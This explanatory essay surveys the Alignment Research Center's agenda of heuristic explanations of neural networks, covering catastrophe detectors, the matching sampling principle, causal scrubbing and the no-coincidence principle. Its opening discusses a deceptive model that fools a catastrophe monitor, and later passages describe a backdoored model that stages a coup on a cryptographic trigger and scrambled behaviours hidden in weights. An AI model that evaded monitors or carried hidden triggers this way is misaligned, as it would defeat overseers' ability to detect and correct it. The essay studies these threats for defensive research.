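ARC acknowledges that it does not know how to build a suitable detector. If M is much cleverer than C, there may be catastrophes that C cannot recognise. A deceptive M that knew which ones could cause one while C continued to output 0. C might also raise false alarms, just as small changes to a picture can make an image classifier misread it. If harmless outputs set off C more often than a deceptive model slips up, the estimate can't distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. Matolcsi adds that a trusted model might not stay trustworthy while running for a very long time and debating with copies of itself. He recalls only a vague proposal for checking this.

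ARC has postponed the problem because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a catastrophe than at specifying a catastrophe worth estimating. According to Matolcsi, ARC used the detector C mostly as an intermediate step and hoped not to need a reliable one later. To guard against a model that fools C, ARC plans to add a second detector, A, which outputs 1 when C outputs 0 for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]. But building A requires mechanistic anomaly detection, and ARC's Mike Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture.

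### Carrying the signal back, and losing it

The argument about effort is the strongest reason for choosing this target, but it assumes that researchers can trace the causes of C's output back into M, and nobody has a method for doing this. Matolcsi thought that having C had not brought a solution much closer, and reports that ARC had no plan for finding one. In 2024, ARC listed finding a score that is sensitive to catastrophe as a major open question.

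Even with such a method, a very small estimate could be useless. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised, and then launches a coup. A random guess at a factor of about half that length would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The estimator's other errors would be far larger than that probability, so Matolcsi expects that training the model to lower the estimate would not remove the plan.

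ARC responds by allowing distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton suggests describing a distribution implicitly, such as all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. Similarly, D could consist of messages that contain two primes whose product is RSA-2048, and on that distribution the model would always launch its coup. But the estimator would have to work from the description alone, and the attacker would have to think of the trigger. ARC accepts that a red team may miss the danger if it doesn't know about a particular trigger and can't produce it.

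Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can make such estimates for ordinary conversation. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many ways.

ARC concedes that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, but argues that good enough ones may be feasible. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a hundred logical conditions, each of which holds for seven-eighths of inputs. It may be infeasible to find out whether any input satisfies them all. If the conditions were random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000, would be a sensible estimate. If training had instead selected conditions that were easier to satisfy together, the information missing from that estimate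 was available during training, and ARC hopes to collect it then. ARC often summarises its standard for a good enough estimate as knowing the probabilities "as well as the model does". Matolcsi writes that he tried for a year to understand what this meant and still can't explain it.

### How the loss comes back in

An explanation that grows with the network has to start with the next-word loss, so the probability of a catastrophe could only become the target after pre-training. By then, a search aimed only at explaining the loss might already have discarded something like the lethality feature.

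In 2025, Hilton and Matolcsi discussed whether formal definitions could avoid the need to explain the whole loss. Suppose a generator network produces D by turning random noise into prompts, and C is also a network. The probability of a catastrophe is then a purely mathematical quantity, and explaining it might require only the parts of M that affect it. Hilton had come to agree with Matolcsi that realistic applications must deal with empirical regularities, which are facts that a model learned from data and that have no further explanation inside it. Hilton and others could think of only one possible exception, the formal version, and they did not find it compelling.

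One reason Hilton gave is that the model would still have learned from real data, so researchers would have to explain what was relevant to the formal event without explaining everything relevant to the loss. They would also have to hope that empirical regularities played no part in the formal event, and the restriction to formal events would make the result less useful. The generator adds another difficulty, because it has to learn from real data to produce realistic prompts, so it learns the same regularities.

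Christiano said in 2026 that ARC no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation for explanations. ARC now hopes to build a single explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. The explanation would leave out unimportant details without structure, and the estimator would handle those by computing for longer. He sees one remaining allocation problem, which is deciding which facts about the outside world to learn from data, and he wants to learn all those that help to predict the loss.

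Christiano admits this makes ARC's agenda look much more ambitious. If a complete explanation takes about as much compute as training, as ARC conjectures, then the probability of a catastrophe is just one of many questions it could help answer, and the main reason for targeting that probability disappears. If a complete explanation takes far more compute, researchers will have to leave something out, and the argument for leaving out whatever has no bearing on catastrophe will be as strong as it was in 2024.

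## The case for explaining the whole input-output function

The expected loss and the probability of a catastrophe are both single numbers, and very different networks can have the same value for either. Suppose 1% of the photographs in an animal classifier's training distribution show animals at night. Network A misclassifies a random 1% of both daytime and night-time photographs. Network B classifies every daytime photograph correctly and every night-time photograph wrongly. With the 0-or-1 loss, both networks have an expected loss of 0.01. If a wildlife park then installs them in automatic cameras, and half of the new photographs show animals at night, A's expected loss is still 0.01, but B's rises to 0.50.

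Deducing B's original loss from its weights might have given a warning, if the deduction showed that B can't recognise animals in the dark. But a deduction that wrongly spread B's mistakes evenly over day and night would also have given the correct loss of 0.01. Explaining the full input-output function would rule out this error, because the explanation would have to get B's behaviour right on each kind of input.

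### From one average to every input

The expected loss and the full function are the two ends of a range. To move along it, one can ask for weighted averages of the loss, in which some inputs count for more than others:

E[w(x)ℓ(θ, x)], for x drawn from D.

If the weight w(x) is 1 for every input, the weighted loss is the ordinary expected loss. If w is 50 for night-time photographs and about 0.505 for daytime ones, it is the expected loss on the park's cameras, because these weights turn a mixture of 1% night and 99% day into an even one. For B, this loss is 0.01 × 50 × 1 = 0.50. Some choice of w does the same for any new distribution that contains only inputs D can produce.

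The weights can also single out one photograph, x₀. If D produces x₀ with probability D(x₀), then a weight of 1/D(x₀) on x₀ and 0 on everything else gives exactly ℓ(θ, x₀). So anyone who could deduce the weighted average for every w would know the loss on every input in the support of D, meaning every input that D can produce. (If the inputs vary continuously, weights on smaller and smaller regions have the same effect.)

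Whether a network's loss on each example reveals its outputs depends on the loss function. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten animals, and its loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A loss of 0 reveals its answer, but a loss of 1 leaves nine possibilities. A language model's loss on one example reveals only the probability it gave to the actual next word. But if any word could follow a text, D contains that text followed by each possible word, and the losses on those examples together reveal all the probabilities the model gave for the next word.

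Most practical questions require more than one average but not every possible average. A park might want the error rate for each of ten animals at each hour of the day, which is 240 numbers. Estimating these takes more precision than estimating the overall average, because large weights magnify errors. If an estimator puts the contribution of night-time photographs to B's loss at 0.009 instead of 0.010, its figure for the park will be 0.45 instead of 0.50. For an input that makes up a trillionth of D, an error of a trillionth in its contribution could make the answer wrong. Reweighting also provides no information about inputs outside the support of D.

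### An explanation that copies the answer

ARC's first attempt at the matching sampling principle had the same weakness, because it also relied on a single number: an accurate estimate of a network's average output. An explanation π could simply contain that number, so "0.01" would be a perfect explanation for both A and B.

To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. For the classifier, c might fix the place and the hour, while x covers everything else about the photograph. M_θ(c, x) is the number whose average we want, which here is the loss. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and that for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G meets three requirements for every tolerance ε:

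1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Averaged over random contexts, G's squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs.
3. G is mechanistic.

In symbols, the second requirement is:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

E_x[M_θ(c, x)] is the true average for one context c, such as the error rate at a certain place and hour, and G(θ, π, c, ε) is the estimate of it. The estimator takes c as an input, but π has to be the same for every c. The left-hand side is the squared difference between the estimate and the true average, averaged over random contexts.

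On the right, Var_x is the variance of the loss among inputs that share a context. Multiplying it by ε² gives the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.1, for example, the estimator has to do as well in each context, on average, as sampling 100 random photographs would.

Network B shows how this helps. If c includes the hour, B's loss does not vary within a context, since it is always 0 by day and always 1 at night. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and the estimate must be exactly right. Copying the average loss of 0.01 into every context would fail, because it would be off by 0.01 in 99% of contexts and by 0.99 in the rest, an average squared error of 0.0099. Sampling one photograph per context would succeed. But a mechanistic estimator can't extrapolate from one photograph to others from the same hour, so π has to include the fact that B fails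 at night.

Network A's error rate, however, is 1% in every context, so an explanation could still just copy 0.01. The new requirement helps only to the extent that the right answer depends on the context. There must also be many contexts, because π could store a table of answers for a thousand of them. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for a table that can't be much longer than the weights.

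ARC limits the length of π for two reasons. It hopes to learn π alongside θ, so updating one should be about as fast as updating the other. It also thinks that an object with much more structure than its size would be an "outrageous coincidence". Unlike the conjecture about the explaining algorithm E, this principle only asserts that a suitable π exists.

The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, but not in every context. ARC justifies this with the example of a network that treats c as a computer program and runs it on x. Since π can't depend on c, accuracy in every context would require predicting what any program does with no information about its structure.

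The drawback is that errors in rare contexts may go unnoticed. Suppose the average variance is 0.09, and the estimate is off by 1, the largest possible error, in one context in a million. This adds only 0.000001 to the left-hand side. The right-hand side is 0.09 divided by the number of samples, so these errors alone would violate the requirement only with more than 90,000 samples. Averaging over questions can therefore hide a rare failure, just as averaging over inputs can.

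### Typical questions and specific ones

In 2026, Christiano restated the aim more simply. He imagines a family of estimators, each with a different computing budget. The estimators should be accurate without any explanation for randomly chosen quantities, such as the average output of a network with random weights. A trained network has structure that they would miss, so they also need an explanation, π, that describes it. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that a single explanation of roughly the same size will be enough to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need n more bits of advice.

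One can think of the extra bits as an allowance for luck. Picking the question with the most surprising answer out of 1,024 is ten bits of selection, as is picking the best of 1,024 random networks, and ten bits of advice are enough to identify the question. This is a small addition to a trillion parameters, and so is the advice for a question that takes a page to state. However, someone still has to find that advice, and Christiano does not say in his restatement how hard this would be.

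When a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what it would mean to explain a chess program, Christiano said he expects an explanation to help predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position (the context), with less computation than playing out the games. If the program deliberately played badly in certain positions, the estimate for those positions should fall, even if its overall win rate hardly changed. He also expects the explanation to identify assumptions the program's play depends on, which would help find moves or positions that violate them and defeat the program.

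No one could learn chess from the explanation, but someone with a precise question whose answer was the rules might be able to extract them from it.

### What becomes of the loss

Under this plan, researchers don't choose π to answer one particular question, so the expected loss is no longer the only quantity to deduce. The plan is closer to the broad ambition in ARC's *AlgZoo* than to its definition of an explanation.

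The loss is still useful as a test. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) argued for deducing the loss at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of compute, and called this "a practical intermediate target". It is more practical than a test over all typical questions because researchers can measure the loss with little compute and don't have to agree on which questions are typical.

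Researchers can also stop an explanation from copying the loss by varying the network, without asking about anything besides the loss. In *AlgZoo*, ARC challenges other researchers to estimate the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters. To score a method, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies. Training several networks from different random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute. In either case, the accuracy changes from network to network, so a method can't succeed by storing one number.

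ARC's work on networks with random weights, by Wu and colleagues, uses the same kind of test. In terms of the matching sampling principle, the weights are the context c, and there is no explanation.

A method that passed such a test would probably have to track how mistakes arise inside each network. Passing would be good evidence of understanding, but it would not guarantee that the method can predict which inputs the network gets wrong. A method could correctly estimate the error rate of every noisy copy of B and still wrongly predict that the errors are spread evenly over day and night. Detecting this would require testing its predictions for day and night separately.

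The loss is therefore still important, but less so than in *AlgZoo*'s definition. Researchers can use it to detect a bad explanation, but not to establish that an explanation is complete.

### The case against explaining every value

Running a network once is enough to find out what it does on a particular input, so no explanation is needed. Likewise, in the matching sampling principle, if c is the entire input and x is empty, the variance is zero and the estimate must be exact, but the estimator can achieve this by running the network once. The difficult questions are about averages over more inputs than anyone could run the network on.

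Explaining the full function would have to mean more than knowing its values, but requiring a reason for each value asks too much, because many have no reason beyond the arithmetic that produces them. Suppose A and B each misclassify 10,000 of a million photographs. One sentence describes B's mistakes. If A's mistakes follow no pattern, recording which photographs it misclassifies takes about 81,000 bits, and the record would not help predict its mistakes on the next million. An explanation of A's loss only needs to account for the 1% error rate. Mistakes like A's are part of what Christiano, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, calls an "exponential amount of unstructured detail", which ARC would leave to the estimator.

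An example from ARC shows what belongs in the explanation and what can be left to the estimator. A logical circuit has 100 input bits, and a rough analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half of the time. The true rate is 49%, which could be distinguished from 50% with about 10,000 samples. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should then include the fact that only ten bits matter. It should leave out the 49% rate, which is a coincidence, and the estimator can calculate that rate by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

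If the estimator only has time to check 512 combinations, it assumes an even split among the rest. If we treat the outputs as coin tosses, its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. The improvement is modest because an explanation can't help much where behaviour has no structure left to exploit, which is also why ARC only hopes to match sampling in general.

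The full function is also defined on inputs that the training distribution never produces. Its output on those inputs may depend on untrained weights, such as those of the unit that stayed off throughout training. If an animal classifier labels television static "zebra", ARC's no-coincidence principle does not imply that there is a reason, because the principle covers only surprising facts, and it is not surprising that some label scored highest.

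However, unfamiliar inputs matter a great deal for safety, which is the best argument for trying to explain the full function. A more realistic aim is to explain the structure that training built and work out what that structure does on new inputs. This would identify B's weakness at night without explaining every label B gives to static.

### How interpretability researchers score explanations

Researchers who want explanations that people can read face a similar choice. They usually propose a hypothesis about what each part of a network does, and need a score for how well it fits. They can check whether the hypothesis accounts for the network's average loss or for its output on each input.

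In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a widely used test of hypotheses about how a network works in *Causal Scrubbing*. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network only encodes whether the input is greater than 3. If so, replacing that part's activation on the input 5 with its activation on the input 8 should leave the network's performance unchanged. If the hypothesis is that a part is irrelevant, one can replace its activation with the one from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows and then measures the loss again.

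Redwood's researchers usually use the method to explain why a model has a low loss, though according to the paper on *causal scrubbing* it works for any expected quantity of the output. They summarise the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. If these are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the hypothesis recovers 80% of the loss. *Causal Scrubbing* notes in its appendix that this figure can exceed 100% or be negative, and is not very meaningful as a fraction.

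The baseline can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. A confident network has a very high loss once its outputs are shuffled, so even a poor result can look like a large recovery. In Redwood's experiments on a network that checks whether brackets balance, one hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. Its scrubbed loss was still 1.22, worse than the 0.57 that would come from giving every input the same probability.

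A more basic problem is that errors can cancel in the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, with equal probability. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another random list. In half the cases, the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. In the remaining quarter, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

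Looking at the loss on each input separately would expose the mistake. So would comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones, which differ by 1 on average. For a language model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two lists of next-word probabilities. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode words drawn from one list using a code designed for the other, and it is zero only if the lists are identical. The divergence is never negative, so differences on some inputs can't cancel differences on others.

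Other scores count how often two outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) expresses causal scrubbing's measure as the expected value of a function that is 1 when the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists interchange-intervention accuracy as another graded measure of how faithful a hypothesis is. To measure this accuracy, researchers replace some activations with those from a second input and count how often the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If they compare only the top answers, they miss changes in the probabilities. The score is also an average over inputs, so a hypothesis could score 99% and still fail on every night-time photograph.

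Redwood's researchers considered comparing the full distribution of inputs and outputs but preferred the expected loss. They explain in the appendix that noise may drive some of a model's behaviour, and matching the full distribution would then mean explaining the noise. Researchers would even have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting. This is the same objection as the one about A's scattered mistakes.

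The choice of score therefore depends on what the hypothesis is meant to explain. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends thinking of causal scrubbing as a method for computing a prediction that a hypothesis makes. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, as in the adding example, where it correctly predicts the average error after the replacements. But anyone who wants to know what the program will do on lists with a different last number has to compare the outputs.

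Neither kind of score rules out empty explanations. A hypothesis can treat the whole network as one part that computes whatever the network computes, for example with a giant table of inputs and outputs. Such a hypothesis would pass both causal scrubbing and a comparison of outputs. According to the appendix, causal scrubbing checks only whether a hypothesis is faithful, not whether it describes a mechanism. ARC's limits on the length of π and the running time of the estimator are meant to exclude such tables.

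Neither score can distinguish between two mechanisms that behave identically on every test input. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can work differently and produce the same sorted lists. If two mechanisms agree on all the test inputs but not elsewhere, then, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* puts it, an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

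In practice, researchers often settle for easier tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) looks for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that perform a task, in networks whose weights are mostly zero. It tests each circuit by mean ablation, which fixes every part outside the circuit at its average activation. The paper reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, a test that gave the supposedly irrelevant parts varying activations from the pre-training data was much harder to pass, though the paper argues that mean ablation doesn't lose too much.

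Redwood's appendix describes how mean ablation can mislead. Suppose a network normally uses one module but relies on a backup when that module is switched off, and the module's average activation is zero. Fixing the module's activation at its average then has the same effect as switching it off, so the backup takes over, performance barely changes, and the module seems irrelevant. If the activation were instead replaced with one from another input, the network would use the wrong information and do much worse.

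## Whether a low loss always has an explanation

Researchers who score explanations of a network assume that a good one exists. But a low loss might have no explanation shorter than a list of everything the network does, just as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row by chance. ARC is betting that this never happens when the result is surprising enough. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the bet philosophically bold but very likely to be right.

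### Gowers's principle

The bet rests on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) called the no-coincidence principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* The principle is that any apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Gowers uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π in the long run, although nobody has proved it. If π contained only finitely many 7s, there would have to be a reason. Nearly all the reasons Gowers can imagine would produce a clear bias within the first million digits, and computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding such a bias.

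Explaining a pattern is different from expecting it to continue. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and someone who calculated only the first twelve decimal places, all 9s, would probably conclude that it was a whole number. Number theory explains the 9s by showing that the number equals 640320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms. The same explanation shows that the 9s stop. ARC wants an explanation of a low loss to similarly help predict where the network's good performance ends.

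### A reason without a proof

A reason in this sense can be much shorter than a proof. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19. A rough argument for it starts from the fact that about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)².

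Whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime aren't quite independent, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half of the time, so the estimate has to double. For divisibility by 3, independence gives a 4/9 chance that neither number is a multiple, but the true chance is 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Larger primes matter less and less, and together the corrections multiply the original estimate by about 1.32. Adding up the resulting probabilities gives a prediction of 440,368 pairs below 100 million, and the true count is 440,312. The predicted total grows without limit as the range grows, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

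Mathematicians find this convincing, but nobody has turned it into a proof. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the best result so far concerns larger gaps. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that some gap of less than 70 million occurs infinitely often between primes. Others lowered the limit to 246 by 2014, and in 2026 it fell to 240 and then, with the help of AI, to 186.

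The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, shows how much longer a proof can be than a reason to expect the result. Mathematicians already had a short reason to expect it to be true. Gowers justified believing it by the same general idea, that the primes behave as a natural random model would predict. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code and that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments. Someone may find a shorter proof.

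ARC calls such a reason a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone points out structure it missed. ARC's Mike Winer writes that when a heuristic argument fails, there should be a more sophisticated one that accounts for the failure. If there turned out to be only finitely many twin primes, for example, he would expect there to be a reason.

### Extending the principle to networks

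ARC applies the principle to trained networks because their loss is far lower than that of networks with random weights. This goes further than Gowers, who restricts the principle to "natural" statements. Roughly, a statement is more natural the fewer particular constants it contains, and a statement about the loss of one particular network with a trillion weights contains a trillion constants. A mathematician could therefore accept what Gowers wrote about π and still doubt that a network's loss must have a reason.

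A critic commenting on an ARC post made a related objection. Many simple programs stop after exactly 100 steps, and usually the only explanation is that someone ran them and they stopped. The critic argued that mathematicians keep finding reasons because their taste leads them to the unusual statements that have reasons. This weakens Christiano's main evidence, that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a computation well enough for their deductions to roughly match experiment.

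Hilton replied that ARC hopes to use the complexity of a statement in place of mathematical taste. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and ARC doesn't claim that those ten have reasons. A true statement that takes n bits to pick out needs a reason only if its chance of being true by luck was far below 2⁻ⁿ.

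Some facts may be true by chance. In an answer published by Edge, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that nobody can prove it. The digits of large powers of two look random, and the chance that a reversed 100-digit power of two is a power of five is below one in 10⁹⁹. We would therefore expect no exceptions, so their absence doesn't need an explanation.

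The same counting applies to a network. Suppose an animal classifier has 100,000 weights of 16 bits each, so specifying it takes at most 1.6 million bits. Correctly guessing which of ten animals is in a photograph carries 3.3 bits of surprise, so labelling a million new photographs correctly carries 3.3 million bits. That is about twice as much as the choice of weights could account for. With ten million photographs, the surprise rises to 33 million bits for the same network. If random guessing is the right comparison, luck and selection together then fall far short of explaining the result.

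### A version about circuits

An argument about "reasons" and "outrageous" coincidences is hard to settle while those words are vague. In February 2025, ARC's Eric Neyman published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which presents a formal conjecture that ARC had formulated in 2023. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn a string of bits into another string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output.

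Neyman considers circuits on 3n bits. A circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

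Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some such structure, and that someone could point it out briefly. Formally, there is a checking algorithm V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. It meets two conditions:

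- For every C with the property, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

V can accept a circuit without establishing that it has the property. Suppose a circuit on 30 bits leaves the first ten unchanged and scrambles the other twenty. Only 1,024 settings of those twenty bits end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does, which would give the circuit the property, is about 37%, so V should accept the circuit if π specifies which ten bits are unchanged.

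With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false. Many theoretical computer scientists think even the 99% version is false, as ARC acknowledged in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Anyone who accepts that assumption but finds the stronger versions implausible therefore has a reason to reject the original.

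A little evidence supports it. Neyman reports that ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits with the property, and that the structure responsible was obvious in each case. It isn't clear whether this would hold for large circuits.

The conjecture also isn't directly about a network's loss. ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but V could have checked this by running the circuit on a few inputs and ignoring π. Also, many kinds of deep random circuit nearly always give the same output, so the property wasn't surprising for them. A commenter proposed using a transformer's low average loss on generated text as the property, but it seems V could ignore π here too. A test on a few thousand texts would separate almost all low-loss transformers from random ones without showing how they work. ARC chose a property that sampling can't detect, which makes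 the conjecture a better test of the general principle but only indirect evidence about the loss.

### Counting the surprise

Surprise accounting is ARC's attempt to measure how good an explanation is. The score has two parts, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once the explanation is given

The surprise of the explanation counts how many things in it worked out for no apparent reason. If two parts of a network match, and the match had an even chance of occurring by luck, including it in the explanation adds one bit of surprise. The surprise left over depends on how likely the result was to happen by chance, given everything in the explanation.

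ARC illustrates this with a logical circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and is built from AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each combination would seem equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE adds one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

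Specifying first that the final gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits of surprise. Over 256 inputs that comes to 106.25 bits, which brings the total to 107.25.

The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. At the leftmost layer, a NOT gate appears in one half exactly where the other half lacks one, and in later layers the two halves match. Recording this for 15 pairs of positions takes 15 more bits. Because of this pattern, the two values entering the final gate tend to differ, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, but the total hardly changes.

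Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds seven bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, and either a statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
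| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC's researchers know there is nothing more to find, barring a fluke, because they built the circuit. They chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would fit that pattern with a probability of about 1 in 2²³, so the construction amounts to 23 bits of optimisation, the same as the total surprise. When the two figures match, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation.

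In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, but in other cases it may not be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to find a better explanation than one that treats the output as random. A good explanation can also be inelegant. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list itself is a good explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

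### Why the loss has a budget

The loss is special because optimisation selects for it, and that selection can account for some of the surprise of a low loss. For the best of 1,024 random networks, the ten bits of selection account for all of the surprise, so even an empty explanation is complete. Gradient descent, however, finds networks whose success on fresh inputs is far too surprising for selection alone to account for. Researchers then have to find structure until the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that selected the network.

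Training provides no such budget for a property that nobody selected for. Suppose researchers ask why a model never tries to seize control, and their best explanation leaves a total of 300 bits. If training never scored that behaviour, they have no number of bits to compare with the 300, so they can't tell whether they have finished. The property might be a by-product of structure that training built to lower the loss, in which case an explanation of the loss already accounts for that structure. Or the researchers might have noticed the property after checking thousands of others, in which case the only selection was their own choice of what to ask about.

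The budget isn't yet a usable number, though, because nobody knows how to measure how many bits of optimisation gradient descent applied to a particular network. The storage size of the weights is far too generous a limit, since an explanation that copied out every weight as a brute fact could stay within it. ARC itself described surprise accounting in 2024 as an informal framework with many missing details.

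### When the reason is hidden

Indistinguishability obfuscation, the cryptographic scrambling that could make a finished network impossible to analyse, might also seem to cast doubt on the principle. Suppose someone scrambles the reversible circuit that flips every bit, so that it still gives the same outputs but no efficient analysis can reveal how it produces them. The circuit still has the surprising property, but its structure seems to have disappeared.

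However, a short reason still exists. The advice string π could contain the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. V would repeat the scrambling, check that the result matched the circuit in question, and use the original to confirm that the property holds. This would work even if everyone had lost the original, since the conjecture requires only that π exist. Obfuscation is therefore a problem for ARC's hope of finding explanations, but not for its belief that they exist.

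ARC's answer to that threat is to record structure as it appears during training. In its 2024 plan, ARC expected to improve the explanation alongside the model, partly to deal with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model for a secret trigger to set off.

The reply works only if the observer sees the scrambling itself, and not just its result. If someone scrambled a piece of a network elsewhere and copied it into the weights halfway through training, a complete record of the training run would show only the scrambled version. Likewise, a company that downloads a trained model can't see any scrambling done beforehand. The small steps of gradient descent seem unlikely to produce deliberate scrambling, but ARC wants its methods to work in the worst case, which requires every possible behaviour to have an explanation.

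### Doubts, and what would refute the principle

Some of the doubts concern the principle that every coincidence has a reason. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls this an unproved and unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) draws on Gowers's account and argues that theorems from complexity theory make it unreasonable to expect good reasons in mathematics.

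David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, finds the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He recalls that ARC went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that didn't seem much more complex than the statement. He is more worried about the next step, creating a formal language for all such arguments. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but no one has created such a language, and Matolcsi thinks one would revolutionise mathematics. He says ARC had made little progress on it and had put the project aside to concentrate on neural networks.

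The critic in the discussion of Neyman's post argued that such a language would have to fail somewhere. Gödel showed that, in a given formal system, some true statements are short to state but have only absurdly long proofs, and the critic expected any formal system of heuristic arguments to have similar gaps. ARC answers that V only has to detect some structure that random circuits lack and that might be responsible for the surprising property; it doesn't have to derive the property. A circuit built around one of Gödel's statements would probably look very different from a random one, so V could accept it for that reason.

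To refute the formal conjecture, someone would have to prove that every fast checking algorithm V either misses some circuits with the property or accepts too many random ones. A commenter pointed out that no one can do this by exhibiting the circuits that V misses, because a proof that a whole family of circuits has the property could serve as π for each of them. Neyman replied that an indirect proof could still show that every V misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

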